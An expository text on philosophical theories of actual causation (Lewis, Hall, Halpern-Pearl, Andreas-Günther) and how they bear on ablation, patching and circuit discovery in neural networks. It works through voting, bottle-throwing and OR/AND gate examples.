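Chains solved early preemption, but they also made the theory count as causes some events that do not seem to be causes. In an example of Hall's, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. He would not have ducked without the boulder, and if he had not ducked, it would have hit him and he would not have walked on. A chain therefore leads from the boulder to his walking on, so the theory counts the boulder as a cause, although he would have walked on without it.

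Hall gives the same structure as a small network of neurons. In equations, where 1 means that a neuron fires:

- B = C and D = C
- E = D × (1 − B)
- F = A × (1 − E)

Suppose A and C both fire. Then B, D and F fire, but E does not. If we set B to 0, E fires and stops F from firing, so F depends on B. B also depends on C. But if we set C to 0, neither B nor D fires, so E doesn't fire and F still does. C's signal through B cancels its signal to E through D, so C can never affect F. Lewis's theory nevertheless counts C as a cause of F's firing.

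Lewis accepted this result. He thought people resist it because they confuse what boulders generally do with what this one did. Boulders tend to stop hikers, but this boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking kept him on his feet. That reply is hard to accept in the neuron case, because C has no general tendency to stop F.

Other examples are easier to explain away. Yablo's *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* adapts one from the philosopher Laurie Paul. Suzy breaks her wrist skiing, so she types a paper she would otherwise have written by hand, and a journal publishes it. The fall seems to explain only why she typed the paper, while the publication depends on her having written it at all. If we separate these aspects of one event, no causal chain connects the fall to the publication. We can't do this with the boulder, because the same act of ducking appears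 in both links of the chain.

Lewis could not drop chains, because he needed them for the case where Billy holds back. Later theories face a similar trade-off. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the strategy counterfactual accounts use to solve overdetermination and preemption gives wrong results in other cases, including switches, which change only the route to an effect.

The choice also affects what researchers find in a neural network. Mueller expects that in these networks, dependence will often fail to carry over from one link to the next. If researchers keep only components whose ablation changes the final output, they can miss those that an important intermediate component depends on. Marks and colleagues had studied how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Their circuit contained a layer 3 feature that promotes the next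 item in a sequence, but none of the features that led to it. Mueller reran the method, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's answer. This found features that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists. Keeping every such local link would make the circuit too large to understand, so Mueller recommends keeping only some.

### Dependence and production

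Hall concludes that no single theory can succeed, because "cause" covers two relations. One is *dependence*, which the but-for test checks. The other is *production*, in which one event helps to bring about another.

The argument relies on a story set years later, in which Suzy is flying a bomber and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. Hundreds of miles from her, he shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. She never learns of it, and the bombing goes ahead. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no process connects the two. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing.

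In a variant of the case, the enemy's base was about to call its pilot home, so he was never a threat to Suzy. Billy's shot and Suzy's flight are the same as before, but the bombing no longer depends on the shot. The events that lead from Billy and Suzy to the bombing therefore don't settle whether it depends on the shot. Quasi-dependence, however, assumes that the process itself and the laws settle whether the process is causal. Hall answers that this assumption is true of production but false of dependence. He also holds that production carries over from link to link and runs through an unbroken series of events, while dependence need not do either.

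| | Dependence | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw and the breaking, when her rock arrives first | No | Yes |
| Each throw and the breaking, when the rocks strike together | No | Yes |
| Billy's shot and the bombing | Yes | No |
| The hiker's duck and his walking on | Yes | No |
| The boulder and the hiker's walking on | No | No |

Hall offers a tentative definition of production. A set of events at one time is sufficient for e if, given the laws, e would follow even if no other events occurred at that time. The set is *minimally* sufficient if no smaller part of it is sufficient. In simple surroundings, each moment before e has only one minimally sufficient set, and its members are the producers of e. Hall also requires that tracing the producers back step by step lead to the same events. When Suzy and Billy both throw, there are two minimally sufficient sets, so the rule does not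 apply. If Billy had stayed at home, there would have been only one, and it would have included Suzy's throw. Her actual throw belongs to a process that matches the one in that simpler case, so it is a producer too.

The definition still relies on an unexplained standard of matching, and Hall restricts it to deterministic laws that allow no backward causation or action across gaps in time. In *Causal Reality*, Strevens disputes the distinction itself, holding that there is one kind of causal reality, which people discuss at two levels. Kistler finds in *Metaphysics of Causation* (2025) that none of the main accounts gives a complete reductive analysis of causation, although some help to separate useful concepts of cause.

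Hall thinks dependence is the relation that matters for decisions. Suppose you care only about your team winning, and it will certainly win if you stay on the bench but probably lose if you play. You should stay on the bench, even though you can help to produce a win only by playing. Similarly, ablation is a good guide for a researcher who wants to know what will happen if she removes a component.

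Ablating attention heads one at a time can be an unreliable guide to how a network produced its answer. It misses heads that produce the answer redundantly, and it can pick out heads that don't produce it at all. For example, if one head stops another from lowering the right answer's score, ablating the first can change the answer even though that head adds nothing directly to the score.

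## An election won by more votes than it needed: the Halpern-Pearl definition

Suppose eleven people vote in an election between Mr B and Mr G, and all eleven choose Mr B. If any one of them had voted for Mr G, Mr B would still have won 10–1, so no single vote passes the but-for test. No single vote is a cause under Lewis's 1973 theory either, because no chain of dependence leads from it to the result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, observe that people call the cause of such a victory "diffuse". That description is fair, but it leaves open whether a particular voter helped Mr B to win.

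Halpern and Pearl published their definition of actual causation in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) calls it perhaps the most prominent current definition.

### Three conditions

The definition applies to a set of structural equations together with a context, which fixes the background facts that the equations take as given. Let X be one variable or a group of variables, and let x be their actual values. According to Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

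- AC1: X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
- AC2: There is a set W of other variables (possibly empty) and a different setting x′ of X such that, if we set X to x′ and hold every variable in W at its actual value, the outcome does not occur.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 removes idle additions, such as the dog's bark added to Suzy's and Billy's throws.

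If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so anything that passes that test is still a cause. If W is not empty, we run the but-for test while holding the variables in W at their actual values. We may choose any variables for W. Variables outside both X and W are determined by their equations.

### Any six voters

Let V₁ to V₁₁ each be 1 for a vote for Mr B and 0 for a vote for Mr G. Mr B wins if at least six of them are 1.

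Mr B still wins 6–5 if we change five votes, but he loses 5–6 if we change six. Any six voters therefore meet AC2, with W empty. They also meet AC3, because changing five or fewer votes never makes him lose, even if we hold other votes at their actual values, which are all for Mr B. A group of seven fails AC3 because it contains a group of six that already meets AC2.

The causes of the victory are therefore the 462 possible groups of six voters. Each voter belongs to 252 of them, and Halpern calls a member of such a group *part of a cause*. He notes that what we ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under his definition. If Mr B had won only 6–5, each of his six voters would have been a cause individually.

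### Earlier versions and the two-cause fire

According to *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020), many definitions in this tradition count C as a cause of E if E depends on C under some permitted intervention on other variables, but they differ over which interventions they permit. The 2001 and 2005 versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition let us set other variables to values they never had.

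Halpern compares the versions using a forest fire. Lightning strikes (L = 1), an arsonist drops a match (M = 1), and either is enough to burn the forest, so F = max(L, M). Under the earlier versions, we may suppose that the arsonist dropped no match. The fire then depends on the lightning, which makes the lightning a cause. By the same argument, the match is a cause too. Under the modified version, we can hold M only at its actual value, 1, so the forest burns with or without lightning. This version therefore counts the lightning and the match together as a cause, but neither one alone.

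| | 2001 and 2005 versions | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: F = max(L, M) | Each is a cause | The pair is a cause, and each is part of it |
| Both are needed: F = min(L, M) | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |

Halpern sees merit in both results. The earlier versions match the common view that each sufficient cause is a cause, while the modified version distinguishes the two kinds of fire. The difference is partly in wording, since he proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the earlier ones. A court that wants to hold both fire-setters liable could treat being "part of a cause" as enough for liability.

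It was hard to limit which other variables we may change. If we may suppose that Billy never threw his rock, we may also suppose that Suzy never threw hers, and then Billy's late throw would count as a cause. The earlier versions of the definition therefore also required that, with X at its actual value, the outcome still occur after we change W, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.

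The 2001 version of the definition was not strict enough. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills a prisoner with another gun. If B had shot and C hadn't, the death would have depended on A's loading the gun, so the 2001 version made A a cause of the death, although nobody fired that gun. The 2005 version requires the outcome to still occur when A loads the gun and we make only some of the other changes. This excludes A, because if C doesn't shoot and B still doesn't either, the prisoner lives.

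Suppose candidate A beats candidate B 17–2, and we then add a candidate C who receives no votes. The earlier versions give the odd result that B's two supporters become causes of A's victory. If eight of A's votes moved to C, the count would be 9–2–8. A and C would then tie if one of B's supporters also moved to C, so A's victory would depend on that supporter staying with B. The modified definition doesn't count B's supporters as causes, because eight of A's supporters could have defeated A by themselves by switching to B. Any group that adds one of B's supporters to those eight therefore fails AC3.

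### Which rock hit the bottle

For the two rocks, the result depends as much on the choice of variables as on the definition. If the only variables are Suzy's throw, Billy's throw and the bottle, the equation is the same as for the fire that needs only one source, so the two throws together are the cause. This is reasonable if the rocks hit the bottle at the same time, but not if Suzy's hits first.

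Halpern and Pearl added a variable for each hit. Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if it shatters:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT × (1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

| Intervention | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0, hold BH at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set BT to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set BT to 0, hold any of the others at their actual values | 1 | 0 | 1 |

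Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, the bottle survives only if Suzy's rock misses, and we can't hold SH at 0 because her rock actually hit. Removing both throws would save the bottle, but the pair fails AC3 because Suzy's throw meets AC2 on its own, so Billy's throw is not part of a cause either.

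The same calculation showed lamp A's role when lamp B was an emergency light, and researchers do something similar when they freeze backup attention heads in GPT-2.

Halpern and Pass defend the technique as a way to study one causal path at a time. Suppose a loan applicant's gender affects the decision through both salary and the lender's view of the applicant's reliability. To find the effect through salary alone, we change gender but hold that view at its actual value. Holding BH at 0 likewise closes the path through Billy's rock and leaves the path through Suzy's open.

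In the resulting situation, Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy throws with perfect aim at a standing bottle, but his rock doesn't hit it. Andreas and Günther reply in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* that this seems causally impossible. They ask why we may suppose this but not that a boulder is rolling towards a hiker even though it was never dislodged.

AC2 permits both. In Hall's neuron version of the boulder case, C sends a threatening signal through D and cancels it through B. If we hold D at 1 and set C to 0, the threat gets through and F doesn't fire, so C is a cause of F. So the modified definition gives the same result that made Lewis's chains look wrong. This impossible combination of values is less worrying in a neural network, because a researcher can ablate one component and freeze another. But the network may then be in a state that no input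 would produce.

### Degree of responsibility

A voter in an 11–0 election seems less responsible for the result than a winning voter in a 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern measure this with a *degree of responsibility*, which they base on the 2001 definition. If X = x is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0. Otherwise it is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on X.

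In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch to Mr G, making the count 6–5, before a given voter becomes decisive. So k = 5 and the voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual result is 6–5, each voter for the winner is already decisive, so k = 0 and the degree is 1, while the five who voted for Mr G have a degree of 0. After a 1001–0 victory, each voter's degree would be 1/501.

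These numbers measure how much else would have to change before one cause became critical. Their total is not fixed; it is 11/6 in the 11–0 election and 6 in the 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to measure fault tolerance. If a system satisfies a requirement in three separate states, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system can survive the failure of any two. A component can therefore do as much as any other and still have a low degree because it has many substitutes.

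The degree of responsibility also depends on the model. Suzy's degree is 1/2 if the model has variables only for the throws and the bottle, because Billy's throw must change before hers becomes decisive. Her degree is 1 if the model also has variables for the hits, because holding BH at its actual value doesn't count as a change. It falls to 1/2 again if we forbid situations in which Billy throws accurately but misses a bottle that is still standing.

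### What the modeller includes

Adding variables to a model can also turn part of a cause into a cause. Halpern extends the forest-fire model with one variable for a fire started by lightning alone, one for a fire started by the match alone, and one for a fire started by both. In the actual case, the first two are 0. If we hold them at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning is now a cause by itself. The same is true of the match.

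Suppose the modeller adds only the variable for "match alone", so that the forest burns if lightning strikes or if this variable is 1. Holding the variable at 0 makes the lightning a cause, but the match is no longer part of any cause. The causes change even though lightning and match produce a fire in exactly the same circumstances as before.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this dependence on the model as a virtue. There need not be one right model, and people who disagree about a cause can argue about which model better represents the aspects of the world they care about, as lawyers already do. This is a good answer when the extra variable records something real, such as which rock hit the bottle. It is less convincing for the fire, where the one-sided model is built to reflect an interest in the lightning, and the lightning then comes out as the only cause.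 The problem is milder for neural networks because the equations are given, but researchers still have to decide whether the variables are layers, heads or features.

### When the equations match and the intuitions don't

Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. The victim survives if the coffee contains an antidote or no poison, and here both are true. This has the same structure as the forest fire with two sufficient causes, so under the Halpern-Pearl definition the antidote is part of a cause of the survival. Yet most people would say that the lightning helped to burn the forest but that the antidote did nothing.

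The equations are the same, so they can't explain the difference. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations", and added a theory of what normally happens. In a later version, by Halpern and Hitchcock, the situation that reveals a cause must be at least as normal as the actual one. To reveal the antidote's role, we have to imagine that the assassin poisoned the coffee and the bodyguard did nothing. On reasonable assumptions, that is not at least as normal as what happened, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

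The same restriction can rule out the boulder, since a boulder does not normally roll towards someone without having been dislodged. But the restriction makes causation depend on judgements about what is normal, and it is not obvious what counts as normal inside a neural network.

### Half a dose of poison

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, objects to where the modified definition draws the line between overdetermination and preemption. In one example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full lethal dose, and Bob dies. If Julie could have given nothing, her dose is a but-for cause, because Jane's half would not have killed him. The pair of doses then fails AC3, so Jane's dose is not part of any cause.

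Now suppose that Julie could have given only half a dose or a whole one. Reducing her dose to a half doesn't save Bob, since Jane supplies the other half. Both doses must change, so the pair is a cause and Jane's dose is part of it. Jane's status therefore depends on which doses Julie could have given but didn't. Jane also becomes part of a cause if two people who each give 99% of a lethal dose replace Julie, although Jane's dose is then a smaller fraction of the total.

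Dyrkolbotn's principle is that "preemption requires proof". Billy's rock missed, which is evidence that something stopped his throw from contributing, but nothing stopped Jane's poison. If Julie's larger dose made it ineffective, the modeller should include a variable for this. Otherwise we should presume that Jane contributed.

In a similar case from Halpern, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river and company B dumps 60. If 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish, only A is a cause under the modified definition. Halpern accepts that the law would typically call B a contributing cause, and suggests applying *degree of blame* to B. This is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected to have, given what it believed beforehand. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the person holding it has a degree of responsibility of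 1, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

This may help a court decide what B deserves, but it doesn't answer Dyrkolbotn's complaint, which is about what the poison did, not what anyone believed. The same complaint applies to neural networks, where many components add to the same score. If one head's contribution is enough for the right answer and another head's smaller contribution is not, the modified definition can leave out the smaller contribution, even though the network added both.

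### A rival that starts from what happened

Andreas and Günther avoid asking what would have happened without the cause. In outline, their 2025 definition tests whether C caused E in three steps:

1. Set aside as few facts as possible until the equations and the remaining facts leave it open whether C and E occurred.
2. Hold the remaining facts fixed and add C.
3. If E follows, C caused E.

For the forest fire, we set aside the lightning, the match and the fire. If we add the lightning back, the fire follows, so the lightning is a cause by itself, and so is the match. For the rocks, we can keep the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. Adding Suzy's throw then implies that the bottle shatters, but adding Billy's implies nothing about the bottle, so the definition counts only Suzy's throw as a cause.

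They argue that this success is a reason to stop thinking of causes in counterfactual terms. But *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory* (Ackermans, 2025) proves that a partly counterfactual definition gives the same answers as theirs in every model. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) proves a similar result. It also shows that the definition is equivalent to one that Andreas and Günther had presented as a regularity theory, the family that includes Mackie's and Wright's accounts. Choosing between these families therefore affects the verdicts less than the dispute suggests.

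Beckers also finds a case that their definition gets wrong. The definition lets us set aside an independent fact only if it is "deviant", for example because it breaches a moral norm. This condition is similar in spirit to Halpern's appeal to normality. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee doesn't. The supervisor's murderous intention is deviant, so we may set it aside, and the trainee's shot is a cause of death. If a trainee surgeon instead saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate, the equations are the same, but the supervisor's intention is proper, so we may not set it aside. The definition then implies that the trainee's operation didn't save the patient.

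Andreas and Günther have proposed seven definitions of causation in seven papers, and Beckers shows that they changed their minds about what separates preemption from a switch. Beckers takes this as a reason not to judge definitions by intuitions about examples. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and thinks the best we can hope for is to show that it is useful.

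### How hard it is to find a cause

The definition's usefulness depends partly on how much computation it takes to apply. To show that X meets AC2, we have to find a suitable set W and new values for X, which we can then check quickly by recomputing the equations. Deciding whether X meets AC2 is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, though finding a solution may take far longer. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP.

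His proof turns a logical formula into a causal model. Variables X₁ to Xₙ all copy X₀, which is 0, and the outcome Y is 1 only if X₀ is 1 and the formula is true. If we set X₀ to 1, each of the other variables becomes 1 unless we hold it at its actual value of 0, so choosing which variables to hold at 0 is the same as choosing which statements in the formula are false. X₀ = 0 is a cause of Y = 0 exactly when some choice makes the formula true, and deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

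For a group of variables, we must also check AC3, which requires that no smaller group would do. Halpern proves that this makes the whole problem D₁ᴾ-complete, where D₁ᴾ is the class of problems that combine one condition in NP with one whose *failure* is quick to check. The problem is harder still under the earlier definitions, Σ₂ᴾ-complete for the 2001 version and D₂ᴾ-complete for the 2005 version. In those classes, even checking a proposed solution can require solving another problem as hard as those in NP.

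These results concern the worst case. The election was easy to analyze because the votes are interchangeable. Without such a shortcut, we could have to search about 10³⁰ sets of variables to hold fixed in a model with 100 other variables, or about 1.2 billion groups of six among 100 attention heads. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses Halpern's modified definition but restricts the search to explicit lists of possible causes and variables to hold fixed. Short lists make the search smaller, but they can leave out a variable needed to identify the cause, such as whether Billy's rock hit.

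## A small network with an OR gate: what each intervention can detect

Consider a unit B in a neural network that adds two inputs but can't go above 1:

B = min(1, A₁ + A₂)

Suppose A₁ and A₂ are both 1. Their sum is 2, so B is 1. If we ablate A₁ by setting it to 0, the sum falls to 1 and B doesn't change. Ablating A₂ instead gives the same result. B is *saturated*, meaning that it has reached its limit, so extra input no longer raises it. Either input alone is enough to bring B to 1, so B acts as an OR gate and the two inputs overdetermine it.

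Gradients miss the inputs too. The gradient of B with respect to A₁ is the rate at which B changes when A₁ changes by a tiny amount. Researchers often use gradients as a substitute for ablation because one backward pass through a network gives the gradient for every component. Here both gradients are 0, since lowering A₁ from 1 to 0.99 leaves the sum well above 1. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used this network to show that both ablation and gradients fail under saturation.

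DeepLIFT compares the network's state with its state on a reference input, then divides the whole difference in the output among the inputs. If the reference values of A₁ and A₂ are both 0, the sum rises by 2 while B rises by 1, so each input gets credit for half of B. Integrated gradients averages the gradient as the inputs move from their reference values to their actual ones. The gradient is 1 until each input reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each input again gets 1/2. Both results depend on the reference, just as the result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. With a reference of A₁ = 0 and A₂ = 1, B is already 1 at the start and neither input gets any credit.

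### Noising and denoising four gates

Noising copies a component's value from the altered input into a run on the original input, and denoising does the reverse. To compare them, let X be 1 on the original input and 0 on the altered one, and let A₁ = X. Four small networks differ in their equations for A₂ and B:

- OR: A₂ = X, B = min(1, A₁ + A₂)
- AND: A₂ = X, B = max(0, A₁ + A₂ − 1)
- Adder: A₂ = X, B = A₁ + A₂
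- Backup: A₂ = X × (1 − A₁), B = min(1, A₁ + A₂)

In the backup gate, A₁ keeps A₂ off, just as lamp A kept the emergency light off. The table shows how much each intervention changes B. Noising and joint ablation lower B from its value on the original input, while denoising raises it from its value on the altered input, where B is always 0.

| Gate | Noise A₁ | Noise A₂ | Denoise A₁ | Denoise A₂ | Ablate both |
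|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising finds both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate, while denoising does the opposite. Heimersheim and Nanda, who worked through these two gates, stress that the interventions are not symmetric. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for any number of redundant components. Without further assumptions, the effect of patching one in does not limit the effect of removing it, or vice versa. Successful patching therefore doesn't show that the patched components are *the* mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes that inference as a common mistake, since other components may be equally sufficient, and recommends testing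 with both noising and denoising.

Using both noising and denoising still misses the backup head. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, which works for noising but not for denoising. Denoising A₂ copies in its value from the original input. That value is 1 in the OR gate but 0 in the backup gate, because A₁ had switched A₂ off. In the backup gate, A₂ is also 0 on the altered input, so both interventions replace 0 with 0.

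A₂ in the backup gate therefore gets the same scores as a component with no connection to B. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a backup that is completely off can have the same activation, ablation effect and even gradient as an irrelevant component.

We can expose the backup by ablating A₁ first and then A₂. B stays at 1 after the first ablation and falls to 0 after the second. The OR gate gives the same sequence, but we can tell the two gates apart by checking whether A₂ was on in the original run.

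Mueller recommends another method, injecting a high activation into an inactive component. Setting A₂ to 1 on the altered input raises B to 1, so this also finds the backup. But it shows only that A₂ can raise B. A component that never activates in practice could pass the same test, so the method finds more causes but may also include components that never act as causes.

### Noising measures two effects at once

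Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general account of why noising and denoising disagree. Let Y(r, m) be the network's output, where r is 1 if the rest of the network receives the original input and m is 1 if the component has its original value. Each is 0 for the altered input. Four runs give everything we need:

- Denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)
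- Noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)
- Interaction effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

The denoising effect is also called the *pure indirect effect*, because nothing but the component carries information from the original input. The interaction effect is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, so

noising effect = pure indirect effect + interaction effect.

The interaction effect is how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the network switches from the altered input to the original one. For A₁ in the OR gate, the output is 1 in every run except Y(0, 0), so the pure indirect effect is 1 − 0 = 1, the interaction effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the two sum to 0. In the AND gate, the output is 1 only in Y(1, 1), so the pure indirect effect is 0 and the interaction effect is 1.

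| Component | Pure indirect effect | Interaction effect | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either input of the OR gate | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Either input of the AND gate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either input of the adder | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A₁ in the backup gate | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A₂ in the backup gate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Despite its name, the pure effect doesn't fully measure a component's importance. In the AND gate, neither input has a pure effect, but B needs both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore treat the interaction as useful evidence about a component's role, not as an error to remove. The interaction doesn't identify the role by itself, however, because A₁ has the same scores in the OR gate and the backup gate.

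Interactions don't require exact thresholds. The first section's logistic neuron outputs almost exactly 1 with two active inputs, 0.993 with one and 0.007 with none. The pure indirect effect of either input is 0.987, so denoising detects both easily. Adding the interaction effect of −0.980 leaves a noising effect of only 0.007.

### When interactions are small

For networks built from smooth functions, as most modern transformers are, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the interaction:

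|interaction| ≤ (change in component) × (change in bypass) × (greatest curvature)

The *bypass* is everything that joins the component's output in the residual stream without passing through the component. The two changes are how far the component's output and the bypass each move between the original and altered inputs. Curvature is the second derivative of the later computation, and it measures how far that computation departs from a straight line.

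The formula for the limit doesn't apply to our gates, because they have sharp corners. But in any network, the interaction is zero if the component doesn't change, if the bypass doesn't change, or if their effects add. It is therefore zero for the backup, where A₂ doesn't change, and for the adder, where the inputs add.

The limit also explains why the choice of prompts matters. If the original and altered prompts are very similar, both changes are small. On prompts about subject-verb agreement, which differ in a single word, noising and denoising rank GPT-2 Small's attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On prompts about the year a war ended, the correlation for the larger GPT-2 XL is only 0.10.

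Some networks used to test circuit-finding methods have hardly any interactions between components. The Tracr compiler turns short programs into transformers, so their correct circuits are known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs from a benchmark collection, and in 99 of them no component had an interaction effect above 0.00001 for any pair of inputs. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so most effects add. A method can therefore do well on these programs while rarely being tested on an OR gate.

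### Interactions within a group

Single-component scores also don't tell us what happens when we ablate a group. Let Y(R) be the output on the original input with the components in R ablated. For a group C, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

Y(none) − Y(C) = Σ noising effects + Σ I(T),

where the second sum covers every subset T of C with at least two members, and I(T) is the interaction within that subset:

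I(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R), summed over all subsets R of T.

For two components, this is

I(A₁, A₂) = Y(A₁) + Y(A₂) − Y(A₁, A₂) − Y(none).

In the OR gate, I(A₁, A₂) is 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1. The two noising effects are 0, so this interaction accounts for the entire effect of joint ablation. In the AND gate, it is 0 + 0 − 0 − 1 = −1. Both noising effects are 1, so adding them counts the same loss twice, and the interaction corrects for this. These signs are the reverse of those in the last table because I(A₁, A₂) is how much A₁'s noising effect grows when we ablate A₂, whereas the earlier interaction was how much A₁'s effect grows when the rest of the network receives the original input.

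Testing pairs isn't always enough. In an OR gate with three inputs, ablating any one or two of them has no effect, and every interaction between two inputs is 0, but the three-way interaction I(A₁, A₂, A₃) is 1. A group of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 interactions, which is 1,013 for ten components.

### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, from game theory, gives each cause a share of the effect. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) defines a component's Shapley value as its marginal effect averaged over all the orders in which the components could be added. It uses these values to divide an attention head's importance among the head's queries, keys and values, which determine where the head attends and what it copies. The shares always add up to the total effect, even when the effect is overdetermined.

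The Shapley value is 1/2 for each input in both gates, so it can't distinguish OR from AND. It averages an input's contribution over the two orders in which we can add the inputs. In the OR gate, the first input we add raises B from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, while in the AND gate only the second raises B. With only two inputs, an input contributes its denoising effect when we add it first and its noising effect when we add it last, so its Shapley value is the average of the two effects.

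It also shrinks as the number of substitutes grows. Each input of an OR gate with ten inputs gets 1/10, which is also its degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's definition. A researcher who keeps only components with a share above 0.15 would discard all ten. (The two measures differ for the AND gate, where each input has a Shapley value of 1/2 but a degree of responsibility of 1.)

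For the backup gate, we have to decide what it means to add A₂. If we give A₂ its actual value of 0, it contributes nothing and A₁ gets all the credit. If we let A₂ respond to the original input, it comes on whenever A₁ is absent and gets 1/2 of the credit. The second choice describes what the network can do, but it credits A₂ with an effect it didn't produce in the actual run.

Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of components, so researchers look for faster methods, such as the approximation DeepLIFT. *MinShap* (2026), a framework for redundant features, assumes that if a component adds nothing to one set of active components, it adds nothing to a larger set. The OR gate meets this assumption, but the AND gate doesn't, because A₁ adds 0 by itself but 1 once A₂ is active. *MinShap* warns that the assumption may also fail for circuits that have strong redundancy or reorganise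 after an ablation.

### Which branches circuit-finding methods keep

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built OR, AND and adder gates into a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. They then tried three methods for finding circuits:

- ACDC is the greedy search described in the first section.
- EAP estimates each connection's effect by multiplying its gradient by the difference between its altered and original values.
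- Edge Pruning learns how much of each connection to keep, under pressure to keep few.

With noising, all three methods found both inputs to the AND gate and both inputs to the adder. For the OR gate, ACDC kept only the input it tested second, because deleting the first had made the second necessary. Edge Pruning also kept only one, because keeping both would have made the circuit larger without making it more accurate. EAP kept neither, because it estimates each connection's effect with all the others in place, and for each input to the OR gate that estimate is (0 − 1) × 0 = 0.

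With denoising, all three methods found both inputs of the OR gate, but ACDC and Edge Pruning kept only one input of the AND gate, and EAP kept neither.

Which input is kept can depend on the order of the search or on Edge Pruning's starting values. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* adds that small differences in the input text can also change which one is kept.

Researchers usually look for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour. Such a circuit needs only one branch of each OR gate, so a better search for it would still leave out the other branch. The smallest circuit whose removal *destroys* the behaviour includes every branch of each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate, so neither search finds all the inputs to both kinds of gate.

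Chen and colleagues therefore run each method once with noising and once with denoising, and compare the results. They classify connections that only noising finds as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as adders. This agrees with the first three rows of the table of gates. The backup's A₂ would not appear in either result.

They checked the classification on GPT-2 Small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND connections, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR connections, removing one did little damage. For adders, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR connections almost always came from heads with the same function, and the AND connections from heads with different functions, as we would expect if the labels are right.

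Combining noising with denoising gave more complete circuits. Removing a circuit found this way reduced performance more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone. Except with EAP, the combined circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour noticeably better, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate. The missing OR branches matter more for predicting the effect of editing or removing part of the network.

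The measured shares of AND, OR and adder gates depend heavily on the method used to find the circuit, so we can't infer from them how common OR gates are in the network. Across three tasks in GPT-2 Small, ACDC's circuits contained nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and adder connections. EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR connections, and Edge Pruning also found few AND connections.

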